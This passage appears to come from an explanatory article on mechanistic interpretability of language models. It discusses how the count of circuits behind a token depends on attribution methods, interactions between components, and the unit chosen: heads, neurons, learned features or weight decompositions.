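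Konda then tested how well groups of neurons from each ranking could classify the curves. The measure was the chance that a random rank-0 curve would score higher than a random rank-1 curve, so guessing gives 0.5. The five neurons with the largest readout weights scored between 0.501 and 0.507. Adding the sixth raised the score to 0.883. With 20 neurons, the readout ranking reached 0.956 and the other ranking reached 0.992.

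Konda fitted a new classifier to the neurons that best separated the curves, so each neuron could get its best weight, but used the model's own weights for the others. Part of the gap between the last two figures could therefore come from the refitting rather than the ranking. The near-chance result for the top five is better evidence that a large weight can be misleading.

This is probably because a neuron's direct contribution is its readout weight times its activation. A neuron with a weight of 2 and an activation of 5 on every curve always adds 10, so it doesn't help distinguish the curves. A neuron with a weight of 0.8 and an activation of 3 only on rank-0 curves adds 2.4 for those curves and nothing for the others, so it helps distinguish them even though its direct contribution is smaller.

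Even the actual direct contributions would miss part of this model's method. The 20 neurons that best separated the curves added an average of 9.71 towards rank 0 on rank-0 curves and 1.19 on rank-1 curves. Konda concludes that the model recognises rank 1 mainly by the absence of support for rank 0. A list of the largest contributors to the right answer on a rank-1 curve would leave out these neurons, because they help by adding little towards rank 0. Comparing the contributions on two prompts with different answers would reveal them.

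### Why late layers get too much credit

In Oskin's GPT-2-sized model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the top components from either half changed about the same number of predictions. The path expansion may explain this. In the simplified model with 12 identical heads per layer, the total size of the paths through any one head is the same in every layer, so removing an early head should have as large an effect as removing a late one. But direct contribution assigns each path's credit to its last head, so the later six layers receive $(1+12r)^6$ times as much credit as the earlier six, which is 1.97 times as much for $r=0.01$.

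The close match with Oskin's figure is a coincidence, since real layers aren't identical and the real model has feed-forward blocks. But the calculation shows that credit can differ twofold without any difference in importance. Oskin also reports that the bias doesn't always appear in models trained by others, so researchers can't correct for it with one fixed factor.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) discusses a related bias against early heads and addresses it with a tuned lens, a learned map for each layer that translates that layer's residual stream into a prediction. Oskin avoids tuned lenses because they are trained separately, so researchers have to understand the lens as well as the model.

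Oskin examined what components in the middle of the network pass to one another. When Oskin described the sender's output by the tokens it promotes at the final layer, as is done to measure direct contributions to logits, it looked unrelated to what the receiver reads (correlation −0.02). The correlation rose to 0.28 when Oskin described both by how the receiver's own layer represents tokens. That is still weak, but it beat a random control in 76% of cases.

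### Tracing a prediction backwards

Oskin also built a dependency graph to recover components that act through others. It starts with the components in the net count. For each neuron in that set, it finds the earlier components that supply its input. The amount that component $v$ supplies to neuron $x$ is

$$e_{v\to x}=\frac{a_v\,\langle w_v,\;\gamma\odot r_x\rangle}{\rho}.$$

Here $a_v$ is the activation of $v$, $w_v$ is the vector it writes, and $r_x$ is the vector that determines what $x$ reads. The learned weights $\gamma$ and the divisor $\rho$ come from the layer's normalisation. Oskin keeps the smallest group of suppliers, usually about a dozen, that provides 90% of the neuron's net input, and repeats the process for those suppliers until no new components appear.

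The graph grew from 53 components to 336 after one step and stopped at 736, or 1.6% of the model. It stays this small because many neurons receive input from the same components. Across all the models Oskin studied, the final graph usually contained 1% to 3% of the components. The graph still leaves out contributions excluded by the 90% cut-off, and, like the net count, it relies on the assumption that contributions of opposite sign cancel.

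The connections are causal. Removing a neuron's eight strongest suppliers reduced its activation to 34% of its original value, while removing eight random earlier components barely changed it. In one example, the model predicted "likely" after a sentence ending "is looking more and more". A layer 8 neuron that favoured "likely" responded to words such as "more" and "very", and its three strongest suppliers were all layer 0 neurons that promoted such words. These early neurons helped produce "likely" by activating the layer 8 neuron.

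But the graph traces dependencies back only through neurons. It includes attention channels but not their inputs, because those come from other positions. Attention channels make up between a third and three fifths of a graph. In the induction example, the graph could include the induction head's channels at the second "D", but it wouldn't trace them back to the record that the previous-token head left at "urs". The figure of 1% to 3% therefore covers the dependencies at one position and leaves out much of the composition between heads.

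Tracing suppliers also didn't help Oskin find sets of components that could produce the token alone. Oskin kept only the components in the graph and replaced all the others, then did the same with an equally large set chosen by direct contribution. On a sample of 28 predictions, the graph kept the token in first place 54% of the time and the direct set 32%. On 150 predictions, the direct set did better, with 65% against 60%. In the released GPT-2, the figures were 87% for the direct set and 65% for the graph. With most components at the position replaced, adding components that wrote towards the answer was more useful for keeping the token first than adding the ones that supplied them.

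### Where direct size is a good guide

Direct contribution can also predict the effect of removing a component reasonably well. For components that regularly contributed to a token, Oskin compared the share of the token's score credited to a component with the drop in the token's logit when that component was removed, and found a correlation of 0.60. Removing a component credited with less than 5% of the score lowered the logit by about 0.3, compared with about 0.8 for components credited with 5% to 15% and more than 2 for those above 15%.

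A correlation of 0.60 accounts for 36% of the variation in how much removing a component hurts performance, so the ranking is informative but leaves much unexplained. The comparison also covers only components that the direct measure had already found, so it can't show how many components with almost no direct contribution, such as previous-token heads, would have hurt performance substantially if removed.

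A component's influence on later ones can also predict its importance. *Every Component Is a Lookup* added up each component's estimated influence on later heads and, separately, on later feed-forward blocks, then compared these totals with how much removing the component worsened the model's predictions on 200 sentences. Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.86 for influence on heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for influence on feed-forward blocks. These figures aren't directly comparable with Oskin's 0.60, which is a different type of correlation and was measured on single tokens.

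Counting components by direct contribution finds those that raise or lower a token's score at the last step on a particular prompt, but it misses others needed to compute that score. Components that direct attention, supply another component's input, or distinguish an answer by being inactive contribute little or nothing to the score directly.

### Measuring interactions

To find those components, researchers can remove them together as well as separately. If removing A costs $\Delta_A$, removing B costs $\Delta_B$ and removing both costs $\Delta_{AB}$, their interaction is

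$$I=\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B .$$

For the two heads in the induction example, $I=3-3-3=-3$. The interaction is negative when each component matters less once the other is gone, as when one feeds the other, and positive when each matters more, as when they can substitute for each other. It is zero when removing both has the same effect as the two separate removals added together.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) used this distinction to revise an account of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Earlier researchers had described the first four feed-forward blocks mostly as a chain in which each block relies on those before it. The first block did have negative interactions with the other three, as expected in a chain. But the third block had positive interactions with the second and fourth, so its function seems to overlap with theirs. Mean ablation and resampling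 gave the same pattern.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures relative interaction as $|I|/(|\Delta_A|+|\Delta_B|)$, which discards the sign of $I$. For the induction example, this gives $3/6=0.5$. Suppose two other heads can partly replace each other, so that removing either has an effect of 1 and removing both has an effect of 3. The relative interaction is again $1/2=0.5$, although this pair overlaps and the induction pair forms a chain. The formula is useful for finding pairs whose effects don't add, but researchers need the signed value to distinguish overlap from a chain.

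The signed value $I$ can be near zero even when two heads interact, because opposing effects can cancel. For example, an early head might feed a later one and also duplicate part of its effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore measures cooperation, or synergy, separately from redundancy. Among ten heads from the "Mary and John" circuit, it found the strongest cooperation between induction heads and S-inhibition heads, with an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003.

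Three heads in that experiment had almost no effect when tested one at a time but mattered in pairs. One was head 9.9, a name mover, so measuring its direct contribution would have identified it even though removing it alone did not. Another was head 4.11, which *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies as a previous-token head. Like the early head in the induction example, it affects the answer through later heads. Direct contributions and single removals can therefore miss different components, and neither replaces testing combinations.

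Larger groups can interact as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and reduced the average margin by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well brought the total reduction to 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from summing the effects of removing each of the 11 heads alone. For a random group of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum of the individual effects.

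Testing every combination of components isn't practical. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and feed-forward blocks, but a model with 46,080 neurons and attention channels has more than a billion pairs, and even more groups of three. Researchers can instead use direct contributions to find the components that write the answer, trace their inputs and attention back to likely partners, and test joint removals only on those candidates.

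The sign of an interaction also helps to count circuits. A negative interaction suggests that two components are steps in one circuit, so the previous-token head and the induction head should count as one mechanism even though removing either destroys the prediction. A positive interaction suggests that the two may be alternatives, although one may be a backup that is inactive in the intact model. Where interactions are close to zero, as for most of the neuron pairs Yavuz tested, the components' effects mostly add, and the number of circuits depends on how large a total the answer requires.

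## Whether the count depends on the unit: heads, neurons, features or weights

The number of parts behind a token also depends on what researchers treat as one part. Oskin measured the same GPT-2-sized model in two ways. The median prediction needed 53 components to reach 90% of its net contribution when every attention channel was counted separately, but only 24 when each head was counted as one unit and neurons were still counted individually. Attention's share rose from 27% to 45% with the second method.

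Counting by heads instead of channels moves attention up the ranking and reaches the 90% target with fewer units, although the model's computation is the same. Both changes occur because a head's contribution is the sum of its 64 channels. If each channel adds 0.05 to a logit, each ranks far below a neuron that adds 0.5, but the whole head adds 3.2, more than six such neurons together.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the unit. Chen and colleagues' two standalone circuits for the "Mary and John" task shared 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their nodes. Researchers may therefore disagree about how many circuits a model has partly because they describe it in different units.

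### Units that the network fixes

Neurons are a natural unit because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so mixing two neurons before that step would change the result. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls coordinates like these a privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits for subject-verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when made of neurons than when made of the individual entries of the feed-forward blocks' output vectors, which are not a privileged basis.

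Attention channels have no special status either. After a head has decided where to attend, it only averages value vectors and multiplies them by a matrix. If $W_V$ produces the values and $W_O$ writes them to the residual stream, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_OW_V=(W_OR^{-1})(RW_V).$$

Replacing the two matrices with the bracketed ones changes the model's channels but not its behavior on any prompt. In the example below, a head has two channels, and each entry is the channel's value multiplied by how much one unit of that value adds to the margin.

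| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 5 |
| Rotated weights | 5 × 1 = 5 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 5 |

The head contributes 5 in both cases, but through two channels in one and a single channel in the other. Oskin counts channels to treat attention and neurons alike, which is reasonable, but the number of channels in a circuit, unlike the number of heads, depends partly on how the weights happen to be written.

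### More features than dimensions

Even neurons may be the wrong unit if the model's concepts don't correspond to individual neurons. Researchers call such a concept a feature, and usually describe it as a direction in the space of activations. A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly so. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this extra room to represent more features than they have dimensions.

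Three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs removes this error. When two features are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when few features are active at once.

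Superposition spreads each feature over several neurons and makes each neuron respond to several features. But a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things, without superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, two features could lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a pair of neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as dimensions, and rotating the axes separates them completely.

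Counting neurons instead of features can make one mechanism look like many circuits. Suppose one feature adds 5 to the answer's margin through ten neurons, each of which supplies 0.5, and the answer needs more than 2 to win. Any five of the neurons are enough, but four are not. An exact count would give 252 minimal sufficient sets of neurons, some pairs of which have no neurons in common, although the model used a single feature.

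Oskin's measurements show that the push towards a token is spread across components. A typical contributing component's output barely aligns with the direction that favours the predicted token (0.07, where 1 is perfect alignment). The components' combined output reaches 0.45, three times the alignment of the best single component. This pattern fits either one feature spread over many neurons or several separate mechanisms adding up.

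### Circuits in superposition

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea of superposition from features to whole computations. A single large network can do the tasks of many small networks, each of which does one task, with roughly as many parameters as the small ones have in total. This works if the small networks can tolerate a little noise in their activations and any one input uses only a few of them. Each neuron in a small network becomes a combination of many neurons in the large one, and the errors from overlap stay small enough to tolerate.

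The number of small networks that fit depends on parameters, not neurons. If each uses $m$ dimensions of the residual stream and $n$ neurons per layer, and the large network has $d_0$ dimensions and $d_1$ neurons per layer, the number is of the order of

$$\frac{d_0d_1}{mn},\quad\text{compared with}\quad\frac{d_1}{n}$$

if every neuron belonged to just one small network. With GPT-2 small's dimensions (768 and 3,072) and small networks that use eight of each, these come to 36,864 and 384. Constant factors could shrink the first figure considerably, but the difference in scale would remain in large enough networks.

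If language models work like this, two circuits that perform unrelated computations will still share neurons. When each circuit spreads over a random fraction $p$ of the neurons, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 33% for $p=0.5$ and 5% for $p=0.1$. Overlap would then depend on how widely circuits spread, so high overlap would not be evidence of a shared mechanism. Removing neurons would also damage several computations at once, so a task could fail because its own circuit lost neurons or because another circuit's errors grew.

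The construction shows what weights can hold, but training may not produce such weights. In Gemma-2, the neuron-level circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.12 on average. That overlap would be equally compatible with circuits in superposition that each spread over about a fifth of the neurons and with separate circuits that share a few general-purpose neurons.

### Merging a feature across layers

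If features are the right unit, researchers first have to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, so researchers can trace a circuit through the transcoder's features instead of the block's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers. If $a^{(k)}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the predicted output of the feed-forward block at layer $\ell$ is

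$$\hat y^{(\ell)}=\sum_{k\le\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{(k)}.$$

The number of paths depends on the unit used to trace them. Suppose four successive layers each contain a "Texas" neuron that receives the same information about Dallas, and three later layers each contain a neuron that uses all four to promote "Austin". Tracing through neurons gives 4 × 3 = 12 paths from Dallas to Austin. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the four "Texas" neurons as one feature and the three "Austin" neurons as another, which leaves one path.

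One path is a better description if the layers only repeat and strengthen a signal than if each layer computes "Texas" independently, because in the second case the model could lose one copy and still answer. The merged graph looks the same in both cases, so researchers would have to test the copies separately in the original model to tell which is happening.

### What learned features cost

A graph of learned features describes an approximation of the model. Error terms make up the difference, and nobody can say what they represent. If a second mechanism runs mainly through the error terms, a count of the labelled paths won't include it.

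The stand-in can also reach the right output by a different route. Suppose the original model computes Y from X in an early layer and Z from Y in a late one, and that X and Z nearly always occur together in the transcoder's training text. A cross-layer feature could learn to detect X early and write Z directly into the late layer's output. It would reproduce the model almost perfectly on that text, but the graph would leave out Y and show one step where the model takes two. Interventions in the original model can reveal the missing step, but only if someone thinks to test Y.

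The count also depends on the choice of dictionary. "Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis" lists two known faults of feature dictionaries. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover, so the general one fails to activate on them. Both change the number of nodes in a circuit even though the model stays the same.

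Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features matched between runs. If the features in a circuit match at that rate, two 100-feature circuits for the same prompt would share 30 of their 170 distinct features, an overlap of 18%. Anyone who didn't know that the dictionaries differed could mistake the two circuits for separate mechanisms.

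### Circuits made of plain neurons

Dictionaries were supposed to make up for their drawbacks by giving much smaller circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this on subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers scored each neuron or feature on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their averages, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

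Scoring the parts with integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG, still gave somewhat smaller circuits for features than for neurons. Scoring them with RelP instead closed the gap. RelP computes a single gradient through a version of the model that treats attention patterns, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as fixed, so that the remaining steps are close to linear. With this method, a circuit of about 200 neurons nearly matched the full model, and removing those neurons eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Part of the apparent advantage of learned features had therefore come from poor estimates of which neurons mattered.

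The figure of 200 also depends on other choices of unit. The study counts one neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and these circuits contain only feed-forward neurons, so they leave out whatever attention contributes. Counting connections gives a far larger number, since the researchers needed about 100,000 edges among 1,000 preselected neurons to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku with learned features. The 23 neurons that they picked by hand from a circuit of 257 formed six groups:

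- capitals in general
- states in general
- Dallas
- Texas
- producing the name of a capital
- producing "Austin"

The researchers multiplied the activations in one group of neurons at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Rescaling any group except the one for states in general could change the model's first choice, and suppressing the Texas group made it name other states' capitals. Rescaling a single neuron from the group that produces capitals was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

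These groups match the ones found in Claude, although the model and the unit are both different. The same answer can be counted as 257 neurons, 23 neurons, six groups or two steps of reasoning, and the groups and steps seem more consistent across units than the number of nodes. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and already knew which categories to expect, which weakens the match as evidence.

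Using plain neurons doesn't make circuits unique. In Yavuz's two-step questions, altering different sets of neurons could often flip the same answer. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz altered four of the four-neuron sets, one set at a time, and let the model write out its answer. The model produced "Simba" each time, and all four sets contained the same two neurons. Those two look hard to replace, while the other two can vary.

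### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. The essay contains the 18-neuron *Lion King* example that prompted Yavuz's study. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so it seemed to combine two unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V-shaped outline, because it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames.

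In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 but, after re-examining the model, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. *I Can See Everything*, a post on the blog thezvi, warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The GPT-2 XL result shows that some of the difference comes from the model, and some may come from what counts as one job.

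IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that partial descriptions of neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something different in combination.

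Oskin's results partly support both views. Using 1.5 million predictions, Oskin looked for a coherent set of tokens that each component helps produce, such as first names or units of measurement, and found one for 48% of components. Only about 0.1% of components promoted just one token. Many components can therefore have a describable function, but that function is usually broad, and the prediction depends on the sum of many components' contributions.

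The number of circuits depends more on how many neurons share a function than on whether each neuron has only one. If 20 neurons each do nothing but favour "basketball", the model still has a great many sets of neurons sufficient to produce that word. But overlap between circuits is more informative when few neurons serve unrelated computations, because two circuits that share most of their neurons then probably share a mechanism.

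### Splitting up the weights

A different approach looks for mechanisms in the weights, which stay the same for every prompt. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W=\sum_c u_cv_c^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. For every input $x$, a small additional network estimates each part's importance, $g_c(x)$, as a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, so a part can be rated unimportant only if partly or wholly removing it doesn't change the output. A penalty keeps the importances low, so that the model needs as few parts as possible on each input.

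The penalty matters because the same matrix can be divided in many ways. Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged, and only one of them is nonzero on any given input. If one part copies the first number and another copies the second, each input needs only one part. If one part instead copies their sum and another copies their difference, each input needs both. The penalty favors the first division because of the inputs the layer receives.

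On this approach, a mechanism is a group of parts that the model needs on the same inputs, even if they lie in different layers. This fits well with circuits in superposition, where many computations can share neurons but the number of independent computations cannot exceed the number of parameters. However, it would give an unexpected count for parallel paths. Two heads that copy the same name on the same prompts, such as A and B in the toy case, are always needed together if the output has to match exactly. Grouping by use would therefore count them as one mechanism, while a test of standalone circuits would count two.

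Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small artificial networks, where they knew which mechanisms to expect. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a toy model of the induction circuit and to GPT-2 small, where it found parts related to concepts such as golf and basketball. These parts are far from a complete account of how GPT-2 small produces a token, so researchers can't yet use the method to count the mechanisms a language model uses.

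### Whether circuits of features vary as much

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits of edges are interchangeable, but did not test circuits of features. These could be more stable, if the varying edges all carry the same few features, or less stable, because the dictionary adds a source of variation that edges between heads and feed-forward blocks don't have.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by training several dictionaries on one model and searching for circuits repeatedly within each. Differences between searches that use the same dictionary would come from the prompts, the search method or real redundancy in the model. Any further differences between dictionaries would come from the unit. Features in different dictionaries don't share names, so researchers would have to compare the circuits by what they do. For example, they could remove from the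 original model the directions that one dictionary's circuit writes, then check whether the other dictionary's circuit still forms. If it does, on prompts where both circuits were active before the removal, the model has a second route that doesn't depend on how researchers divided it up.
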